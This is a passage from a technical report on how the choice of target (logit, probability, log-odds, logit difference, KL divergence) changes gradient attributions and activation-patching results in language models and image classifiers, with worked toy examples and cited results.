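The bracketed term compares the chosen token with the other tokens, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability, so the log-probability already contains a contrast with every other token. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out the extreme case where an input raises every logit at the same rate. The gradient of the probability with respect to that input is then zero, but the gradient of the logit can be any size.

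*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) applies Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients at a late layer of an image classifier, to a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The heatmap highlights both animals when the target is the logit for "tiger cat", but not the dog when the target is the probability. The paper proves that the probability heatmap amounts to the cat's logit heatmap minus the logit heatmaps of the other classes.

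In the cross-entropy gradient for a language model, the correct token's term has weight $1 - p_c$, and the rivals' weights add up to the same amount. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) writes out this gradient and calls the correct token's term dominant, which would justify scoring attention heads by that token alone. But if one rival holds most of the remaining probability, its term carries almost as much weight as the correct token's.

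### The three-token example

The toy model from the start of the report has logits $A = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, $B = 3x_1$ and $C = 0$. At the input (1, 1), the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006. The table gives the gradient at that input and the integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0). Its last row is the log-odds of A, $\log \frac{p_A}{1 - p_A}$.

| Target | Gradient, $x_1$ | Gradient, $x_2$ | Integrated, $x_1$ | Integrated, $x_2$ |
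|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of A | 0.015 | 0.218 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability of A | 0.018 | 0.249 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Cross-entropy loss | −0.018 | −0.249 | −0.28 | −0.68 |
| Log-odds of A | 0.14 | 2 | 0.64 | 2 |

$x_1$ ranks first when the target is the logit, and $x_2$ ranks first for every other target. $x_1$ raises the logits of A and B equally, so it can increase A's probability only by reducing C's. At (1, 1), C's probability is already close to zero, so the log-probability gradient for $x_1$ is tiny. Integrated gradients attributes more to $x_1$ because its path starts where all three tokens have a probability of one third, and raising $x_1$ there still shifts probability from C to A and B.

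In the gradient columns, every target except the logit gives $x_2$ about 14 times the score of $x_1$, because at any one input those gradients are multiples of one another. But the factors relating them change along a path, so the ratios of the integrated scores differ. They are about 2.8 for the probability, 2.4 for the log-probability and 3.1 for the log-odds.

### Rankings on a real model

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested how much the choice matters in practice. The experiment ran integrated gradients from a zero baseline on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The table compares the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens:

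| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because those two targets have proportional gradients at every input. Nguyen explains the difference by the probability's extra factor of $p_c$, which can reorder tokens only by giving more weight to the part of the path where $p_c$ is high. Numerical error may also contribute. In a separate test of the same model on 60 questions, the sum of the attributions missed the total that completeness requires by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps, because the model kept switching subnetworks along the path. Without a comparison of two runs on the same target, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the target.

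In image classifiers, Lerma and Lucas saw the pattern that the algebra predicts. In their example, replacing probability with log-probability barely changed the heatmap from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one input, but changed the heatmap from a variant that follows a path from a baseline.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which checks whether attribution methods find a trigger planted in a model, also found large differences between logit and probability targets for gradient-based methods. The differences narrowed as the number of classes grew. The correlations for OLMoE are far from 1, although this trend would suggest a small difference for a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible tokens.

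### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the most serious objection to logits as targets. Softmax ignores a shift common to all the logits, even one that depends on the input. Take any function $g(x)$ and define new logits $\tilde{z}_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x)$. The probabilities and the loss stay the same for every input, and so do their gradients, but the logit gradients become

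$$\nabla \tilde{z}_k = \nabla z_k + \nabla g$$

Since $g$ is arbitrary, so is the new logit gradient. In the toy model, two simple choices of $g$ are enough to remove either input from the explanation:

| Added to every logit | Logit A becomes | Logit share of $x_1$ | Logit share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3x_1 + 2x_2$ | 3 | 2 |
| $-3x_1$ | $2x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $-2x_2$ | $3x_1$ | 3 | 0 |

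All three models make identical predictions, and integrated gradients of the log-probability gives 0.28 and 0.68 for each.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect by altering a standard image classifier without changing its final outputs. Heatmaps based on the altered network's logits highlighted the same irrelevant corner in each of their example pictures, while heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change.

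Shifts don't change loss gradients, but other manipulations can. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can greatly change its gradient while hardly changing the loss. They also warn that the loss gradient is close to zero on inputs the model classifies confidently, so a little noise from training can swamp it.

### Shifts in trained models

Logit gradients usually give sensible heatmaps, which is odd if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because an ordinary classifier's logits also reflect how typical an image is of its class. The gradient of the "dog" logit would then show what makes the picture look like a typical dog photograph, rather than what makes the model choose "dog" over "wolf".

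To test this, they trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the first version, an extra training term pushed the logits towards the real distribution of images, and in the second it pushed them away. The first version's gradients were better than the ordinary network's at identifying pixels that could be removed without loss of accuracy, and the second version's were worse. But a third version, with only a penalty on large gradients, also did well. Smoother gradients could therefore explain the improvement, whether or not the logits match the real distribution of images.

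In language models, the shift is directly measurable as the mean of all the logits. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured its size at each position in a set of Wikipedia text. The table gives the 99th percentile:

| Model | Size of the mean logit, 99th percentile |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 100 |
| GPT-2 | 264 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 274 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 |
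| Pythia-160M | 757 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 |

Subtracting the mean from every logit did not change any model's prediction quality, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In some models, this shift is much larger than the differences of a few units that decide between tokens.

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, explain how the mean logit moves away from zero. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final hidden state with that token's output vector, so the mean logit is the dot product of the hidden state with the average output vector. During training, the output vectors drift away from zero together. The cross-entropy loss does not correct this, because it does not depend on the mean logit. Some developers add a penalty called z-loss, which keeps $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$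 small. This limits the mean logit but does not hold it at zero. Subtracting the average output vector from every output vector after each training step holds the mean logit at zero without changing the predictions.

A large shift in the logits distorts gradients only if it varies with the input. If the mean logit were 264 on every prompt, its gradient would be zero. The shift probably does vary, because it depends on the hidden state. Any component that writes along the average output vector then gets credit for changing a logit, even though that change does not affect the prediction. Kim's measurements do not show how much this changes attributions.

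Even a constant offset in the target can distort the scores of some methods. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested methods from the layer-wise relevance propagation family, whose scores must add up to the target's full value instead of its change from a baseline. GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100, so the scores summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples. AttnLRP then scored 6% on a faithfulness test where chance is about 50%, so it ranked the tokens almost backwards. Chen and colleagues replaced the raw logit with the logit minus the vocabulary mean.

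This centred logit is an easy fix, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that TransformerLens, a popular library for studying language models, centres logits by default. In the toy model, the centred logit of A is $x_1 + \frac{4}{3}x_2$, which already ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$. But the plain mean counts every token equally, however unlikely. So $x_1$ still gets a score of 1, all of it for raising A's logit relative to that of C, which the model was never going to choose. The log-probability instead weights the other tokens by how likely they are.

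### Saturation

The argument for using logits is that probabilities barely change when they are close to 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Transformer components add to the residual stream, and hence roughly to the logits, so a constant contribution looks constant only on the logit scale.

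In the gradient formulas, the bracket that compares the token with its rivals is multiplied by $p_c(1 - p_c)$ for the probability and by $1 - p_c$ for the log-probability. The probability is therefore insensitive when the token is very likely or very unlikely, and the log-probability only when it is very likely. Adding a constant of 5 to logit A in the toy model would raise the probability of A to 99.9% and shrink the log-probability gradients about 130-fold, to 0.0001 and 0.0019, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ would affect the logits exactly as before.

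The insensitivity at low probabilities can hide parts of a model that work against the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name in the indirect object identification task. Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping one name, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of 0.027, so the test missed one of the two heads, which caused a drop of 0.022. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the test missed both heads. The test detected both heads in each experiment when it measured the difference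 between two names' logits, which also cancels any shift common to both.

This is an argument against using probability as the target more than against softmax. Log-probability has no lower limit, so a head that cuts a token's probability from 0.0005 to 0.00005 lowers its log-probability by 2.3, the same amount as a cut from 0.5 to 0.05.

The choice of target can also change where a computation appears to take place. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to see where the model recalls facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, the total effect was larger at the subject's last token, at 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens. When they measured a logit difference instead, it was smaller at the last token, at 0.77 times the effect at the middle tokens.

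*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, gives reasons to look at both logits and probabilities. Logits can reveal a component that pushes an answer below the average token, whereas after softmax both have probabilities near zero. Probabilities allow comparisons between models with different logit scales, and they separate a change in one answer from a change across the whole vocabulary.

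Lerma and Lucas recommend choosing the target to suit the attribution method. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the input itself, where the network may be saturated, so it may do better with logits. Integrated gradients also covers the earlier part of the path, so they prefer probabilities for it. The toy model supports this, since $x_2$ gets a log-probability gradient of 0.25 at the input but an integrated score of 0.68. However, how well this works depends on the baseline. If the model already gives the token a probability of 99% at the baseline and 99.99% at the input, the log-probability rises by only 0.01, while the log-odds rise by 4.6. By completeness, the integrated gradients scores for the log-probability then sum to only 0.01.

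### Log-odds

The log-odds in the last row of the toy table avoid both problems. They equal $z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$, and their gradient is exactly the bracket, with no factor in front:

$$\nabla \log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c} \nabla z_k$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the log-odds unchanged, and their gradient does not fade as the model becomes confident. In the toy model, the log-odds gradients stay at 0.14 and 2 after 5 is added to logit A. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proposes the negative log-odds for this reason, in place of the cross-entropy loss, when tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples. The algebra is the same when attributing outputs to words or attention heads.

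Switching the target from log-odds to loss doesn't change a ranking by plain gradients on one prompt, because it multiplies every score by the same number. It does matter when scores from several predictions are added together, as with a loss over a whole answer. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.999, the cross-entropy loss multiplies the gradient of the first token's log-odds by 0.5 and the second's by 0.001, so the total mostly explains the tokens the model was unsure about. This is useful for finding out why the model was unsure, but log-odds are better for finding out what made it confident.

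## Contrasts: why this token and not that one

The log-odds compare a token with all its rivals. A user can also pick a single rival, called the foil, and ask why the model ranked the chosen token above it. The target is then the logit difference $z_t - z_f$, where $t$ is the chosen token and $f$ is the foil. This difference equals $\log(p_t/p_f)$ and, like the log-odds, does not change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

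*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that explanations of language models need such contrasts because each next-token prediction involves several distinctions at once, such as part of speech, number, tense and meaning. An attribution of one token's logit mixes the evidence for all of them. The paper's example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". In the contrastive explanations, "dog" favours "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" favours it when the foil is "walking".

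### Choosing the foil

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If it relies on the same words as a person would, different foils should bring out different parts of the sentence:

| Foil | What it shares with "Paris" | What separates them | Words that should get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parisian" | The place | Grammar | "city of", which calls for a name |
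| "bread" | Both are nouns | Topic | "city" and "Eiffel Tower" |
| "Rome" | Both are cities | Fact | "Eiffel Tower" |

Using GPT-2, Yin and Neubig grouped foils whose explanations highlighted similar context. When the target was "he", one group was female pronouns. When it was "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "Italian". The context that favours "black" therefore depends on which sense of the word the foil contrasts with.

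*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) measures how much the foil can matter. The model it studies predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models often predict entailment when the second sentence only reuses words from the first. The researchers removed information about this overlap from the model's internal representation and recorded the change in $p_t/(p_t + p_f)$. For predictions of entailment, the change was 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil but only 0.006 with "contradiction".

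### Tests on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig made contrastive versions of three methods. For gradient times input and for erasure, which replaces one word with zeros, the contrastive score is the token's score minus the foil's. The contrastive version of gradient length subtracts the foil's logit from the token's before taking the gradient, because subtracting the two gradient lengths afterward is not equivalent.

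They tested these methods on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the foil is "herself" and the evidence is "teenagers". On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked the evidence higher than the ordinary versions did, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the evidence and the prediction.

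The test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would name, but in "Many people have", both "many" and "people" reveal the plural. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues therefore dropped two groups of sentences when they repeated the test in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023).

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They collected 4,000 answers on 20 easily confused word pairs, and GPT-2 was wrong in half of the cases:

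| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for both methods, an increase Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. But when GPT-2 was wrong, the students still did little better than chance. For erasure, the foil increased the share of explanations rated useful by 18 points.

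ALTI-Logit, a method from Ferrando and colleagues, divides the logit difference among the words without using gradients. Apart from a normalisation step, the final logits are a sum of what each layer writes to the residual stream, and an attention layer's output is a sum over the positions it reads from. Each position in each layer therefore has its own share of the difference. But by the middle layers a position holds a mixture of several words, so ALTI-Logit splits each share according to an estimate of the mixture. In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

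ALTI-Logit matched the grammatical evidence better than gradients or erasure on models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. In one sentence where GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit identified the subject, "report", while the three contrastive methods from Yin and Neubig did not and disagreed with one another. However, its word scores include only the attention layers' contributions, not the MLPs' own.

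### What a contrast leaves out

A contrast gives no credit to anything that supports both tokens equally. Jacovi and colleagues show this for the last layer, where each logit is the dot product of a hidden state $h$ with that token's weight vector $w$:

$$z_t - z_f = (w_t - w_f)^{\top} h$$

Any part of $h$ at right angles to $w_t - w_f$ raises or lowers both logits by the same amount, so it cancels in their difference. People's explanations work in a similar way. Someone explaining why a firm hired a candidate instead of turning them down won't mention that the candidate applied, because a rejection would also have required an application.

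Whether this is a benefit depends on the question. Zhang and Nanda imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. They count it as an advantage that the logit difference ignores this head, because they want to know how a model picks the right name. But a user who asks why the model predicts a name at all needs to find that head. The foil must lack the property that the user wants to explain. If a model answers an English question with "oui", the foil "yes" can show why it answered in French, but "non" cannot because it is also French.

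The logit difference also gives the same score to a component that raises the chosen token's logit by 2 and one that lowers the foil's logit by 2. To tell them apart, the user has to look at the two logits separately.

### Probability against logit difference

Zhang and Nanda's test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, whose results with noise appeared earlier, also used matched prompts. They had 145 pairs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then added up the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the effects at its middle tokens:

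| Corruption | Probability of the right answer | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The ratio compares positions within the subject, so it does not show which layers matter or how the subject compares with the rest of the prompt. With matched prompts, measuring probability suggests that recall depends mostly on the subject's last token, while measuring the logit difference gives a nearly even split between positions.

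Zhang and Nanda do not explain the gap, but the shape of the softmax function could produce it. Suppose only two answers are possible and the correct one starts 4 logits behind, with a probability of 1.8%. A patch that adds 2 logits raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and a patch that adds 4 raises it by 48. The second patch has twice the effect on the logit difference but almost five times the effect on the probability.

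Other choices also changed the apparent location. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but using matched prompts did not, whatever the target. Restoring several layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, so part of the peak came from patching them jointly.

On the indirect object identification task, probability can miss heads that oppose an already unlikely answer. The table shows how this problem combines with the choice of matched prompt. GPT-2 small has three known heads that copy the right name to the output and two that oppose it:

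| Change to the prompt | Target | Copying heads found | Opposing heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the repeated name for the other name | Probability | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Swap the repeated name for the other name | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Replace both names in the first clause | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Replace both names in the first clause | Logit difference | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

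When the target was the logit difference, replacing both names revealed every copying and opposing head, but none of the four heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Swapping the repeated name revealed three of those four. So even with a good target, the baseline can hide part of the computation.

Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on these choices when they tested models on comparing years and completing Python documentation. On arithmetic, they examined an earlier measure that divides the change in probability by the starting probability. With matched prompts, the starting probability is often tiny, so dividing by it greatly exaggerated the peak. They recommend the logit difference, with matched prompts where possible.

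### Direct and total effects

Even when the target is a logit difference, a component's score can depend on how the researcher measures its effect. Direct logit attribution counts only what the component writes straight to the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that, if the final normalisation stays fixed, a component with output $C_i$ contributes $w_t^{\top} C_i$ to the logit of $t$, or $(w_t - w_f)^{\top} C_i$ to the difference between the logits of $t$ and $f$. The method takes one run of the model and has an implicit baseline of zero.

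Ablation and activation patching measure the total effect, which includes any changes in later layers. To define the direct effect on a target $Y$, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replace an activation $Z$ with $z'$ but hold every other activation, $M$, at its original value $m$:

$$\text{direct} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y$$

A head that detects the repeated name can have a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because its output matters only through the heads that read it.

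In most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, later layers often made up for much of the loss. This effect was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

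### How later layers compensate

Two kinds of compensation give the same pair of scores. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference:

| Later component | Logit difference before ablation | Logit difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| An MLP that cancels 70% of the head's contribution | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 |
| A backup head that adds 0.7 only when the first head is missing | 1 | 0.7 |

The head's direct contribution is 1 in both rows, and removing it causes a total drop of 0.3. Both numbers are correct, but neither shows which kind of compensation took place. McGrath and colleagues found both kinds in their examples. After the ablation, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that had been pushing down the top token pushed it down less.

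Rushing and Nanda found compensation for individual heads across several families of models. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the same step then amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after ablation, and no other component responds, then

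$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

For example, if the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. The formula also holds for a logit difference. If the difference is 3 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the difference falls by 0.45, so a close foil removes most of this distortion. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalisation offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise against zero ablation, which changes the stream's size the most.

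The baseline can also affect compensation by other components. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. The target was the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their value on the original statement ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on a matched statement with the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed an almost straight line:

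$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.7$. The unit contributes −0.7 in the original run, 0 at the midpoint and +0.7 at the opposite value. It responds in the same way throughout, even though the last figure looks like a backup switching on. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set $\lambda$ to a different value, and that value also varies between prompts, so the three methods reveal different amounts of compensation.

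Of the 81 later units that could respond, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there. However, they tested mainly one task and chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the result does not rule out true backups elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. Removing ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt made backup heads contribute more and almost eliminated the suppression of copied tokens.

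Backups are hard to find because they may do nothing in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that scoring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method first removes a main group of components, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. This recovered the known backup heads for indirect object identification.

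Compensation is less of a problem when a researcher only needs a list of important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these stay near the top of the list even if ablation understates their effects. To measure how much a component matters, a researcher should report both its direct and its total effect, because a large gap between them shows that later layers change the component's effect.

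### Matching the baseline to the foil

A contrastive target can fail to produce a contrastive explanation if the baseline is unrelated to the foil. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) gives an example from image classification. Suppose a user applies integrated gradients to the probability of "apple" minus the probability of "orange", with a black image as the baseline. The probability of "orange" is likely to stay near zero all the way from the black image to the photograph of an apple, so its attributions are also near zero and the result is nearly the same as an ordinary explanation of "apple". It may highlight the apple's round shape, which doesn't distinguish it from an orange.

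This argument is weaker for logits, which don't have to stay near zero. In the toy model, the logit of B rises by 3 between the zero baseline and the input, so subtracting that logit removes the credit that $x_1$ would otherwise get.

GANMEX builds the baseline from the foil class. It looks for an image $\tilde{x}$ that is close to the original, realistic, and an example of the foil according to the classifier:

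$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \big( \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_f(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

$R$ is the probability that the image is realistic, and $S_f$ is the classifier's probability for the foil. Shih and colleagues train an image generator to approximate this search, using the classifier in training. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the ideal baseline keeps the curve on the left, erases the top right corner and closes the lower loop. The unchanged pixels match the baseline and receive no attribution, so the heatmap shows only the strokes that distinguish the two digits.

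Shih and colleagues tested this on pictures of objects pasted onto background scenes. The foil had either a different object or a different scene. They divided the average attribution in the shared part of the picture by the average in the part that differed, so lower is better:

| Baseline | Different object | Different scene |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the foil class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
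| Random training images of the foil class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The figures for the nearest training image may contain a misprint, because the published overall score of 0.852 is far below their average. When only the scene differed, the black baseline gave the shared object more than twice as much attribution per pixel as the scene. GANMEX removed most of this error, but the object still got slightly more than the scene. The method needs enough images of each class to train the generator. Shih and colleagues leave classifiers with many classes as an open problem.

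For language models, a matched prompt can serve the same purpose without a generator. Suppose the target is the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" on "The Colosseum is in". A suitable baseline is "The Louvre is in", where the foil, "Paris", is the right answer. If the difference is 6 on the Colosseum prompt and −6 on the Louvre prompt, the attribution must explain a change of 12, which includes both the rise of "Rome" and the fall of "Paris". With "Big Ben is in" as the baseline, the logit of "Paris" may hardly change, so the contrast mostly explains the rise of "Rome". A noise baseline has no right answer to use as the foil, so Zhang and Nanda had to take the foil from the matched prompt in their noise experiments.

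## Whole distributions, whole answers and outcomes

A logit difference compares a chosen token with a foil, but many behaviours have neither. A translation can begin with any of several good words, and a solution to a maths problem is only right or wrong once it is complete. In these cases, the target can be the whole next-token distribution, the probability of a complete answer, or a grade given to that answer.

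### KL divergence from the original prediction

KL divergence compares a changed prediction $q$ with the original prediction $p$:

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This measure is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. It doesn't require a correct answer, so it works for any task. Hanna and colleagues note that this is why earlier work recommended it for activation patching.

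Its gradient, however, is useless at the original input. If $z$ are the logits behind $q$, then $D$ equals $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k p_k z_k$ plus a constant, so

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

Before anything changes, $q = p$ and all these derivatives are zero. By the chain rule, so is the gradient with respect to every input and activation. Attribution patching therefore fails with this target. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) avoided the problem by using a task-specific target.

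One remedy is to use the curvature of $D$. If a small change moves each logit by $\delta_k$, then

$$D \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k \delta_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k \delta_k\Big)^2\right)$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A shift common to all the logits has no variance, so it gets no credit.

Another remedy is to follow a path. Away from the original input, $q$ differs from $p$ and the gradient is no longer zero. The table applies both remedies to the toy model, whose logits are $3x_1 + 2x_2$, $3x_1$ and 0, at the input (1, 1):

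| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $D$ at the input | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order estimate of setting one input to 0 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Actual $D$ after setting one input to 0 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), sign reversed | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The second-order estimate ranks the inputs correctly but is too low, because setting an input to 0 is not a small change. The integrated scores add up to 0.70, the divergence when both inputs are 0.

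EAP-IG, the path method that Hanna and colleagues introduced for edges, can therefore use KL divergence as its target, although only four of its five steps contribute because the last is the clean prompt itself, where the gradient is still zero. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG no longer fell far short of real activation patching when KL divergence was the target. On a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", the KL version found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully preserved performance, while the circuit from plain attribution patching preserved only half. Circuits from real patching did not fully preserve performance either, so Hanna and colleagues suspect that the KL version may have left out heads that work against the right answer.

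KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change. Removing a component can produce the same divergence whether it makes the right answer more or less likely.

The KL version of EAP-IG was still a standard comparison in late 2026. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it against a method that finds gradient directions shared by many prompts and their paraphrases, without needing a corrupted prompt. On the six GPT-2 tasks they plot, the new method did about as well as EAP-IG or better. But they scored every method by its effect on each task's own measure, such as a logit difference, so the test does not show which method best explains the whole distribution.

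### A token, the distribution or the model's confidence

*Jacobian Scopes*, which appeared earlier for its evidence on zero baselines, offers three targets that each need only one backward pass. Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation, $W$ the matrix of output vectors, so that the logits are $Wh$, and $J_t = \partial h / \partial x_t$ the effect of token $t$'s embedding on $h$. The user picks a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states, and token $t$ gets the score

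$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert$$

To a first approximation, this is the furthest a unit-length change in the token's embedding can move $h$ along $v$. It measures sensitivity, so it has no baseline and no sign.

| Name | Target | Direction $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | One token's logit | $w_c$, that token's output vector |
| Fisher Scope | The whole distribution | $u_1$, the direction in which a small change to $h$ alters the distribution most |
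| Temperature Scope | Confidence | $\hat{h} = h / \lVert h \rVert$ |

Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient length. Fisher Scope comes from the curvature of KL divergence. In terms of $h$, that curvature is the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W$$

Its eigenvectors $u_i$ are independent directions in the space of hidden states, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the distribution's sensitivity to a change along $u_i$. For small random changes to token $t$'s embedding, the average KL divergence is proportional to

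$$\sum_i \lambda_i \lVert u_i^{\top} J_t \rVert^2$$

Fisher Scope keeps only the largest term. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, the top direction accounted for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, but Liu and colleagues found that using 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

Temperature Scope treats the length of $h$ as the model's confidence. If the direction of $h$ stays fixed, a greater length multiplies all the logits by the same factor and sharpens the distribution. A token can also change the model's confidence by turning $h$ towards one answer, but this target doesn't measure that effect. In models like LLaMA, the final normalisation also limits how much the length can vary, because it scales the hidden state to a fixed length and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. If all those weights were equal, $h$ would have practically the same length on every prompt, and every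 token would score about zero.

Liu and colleagues show where each target is useful. When LLaMA-3.2 3B translated a line of Dante that can be phrased in many ways, Fisher Scope traced the prediction to the relevant source phrase, while a logit target would have explained only one arbitrarily chosen word. When a LLaMA model continued a series of numbers, it spread its prediction over about 20 neighbouring values. Semantic Scope showed only what favoured the single value "84", while Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches of the series that resembled the latest one.

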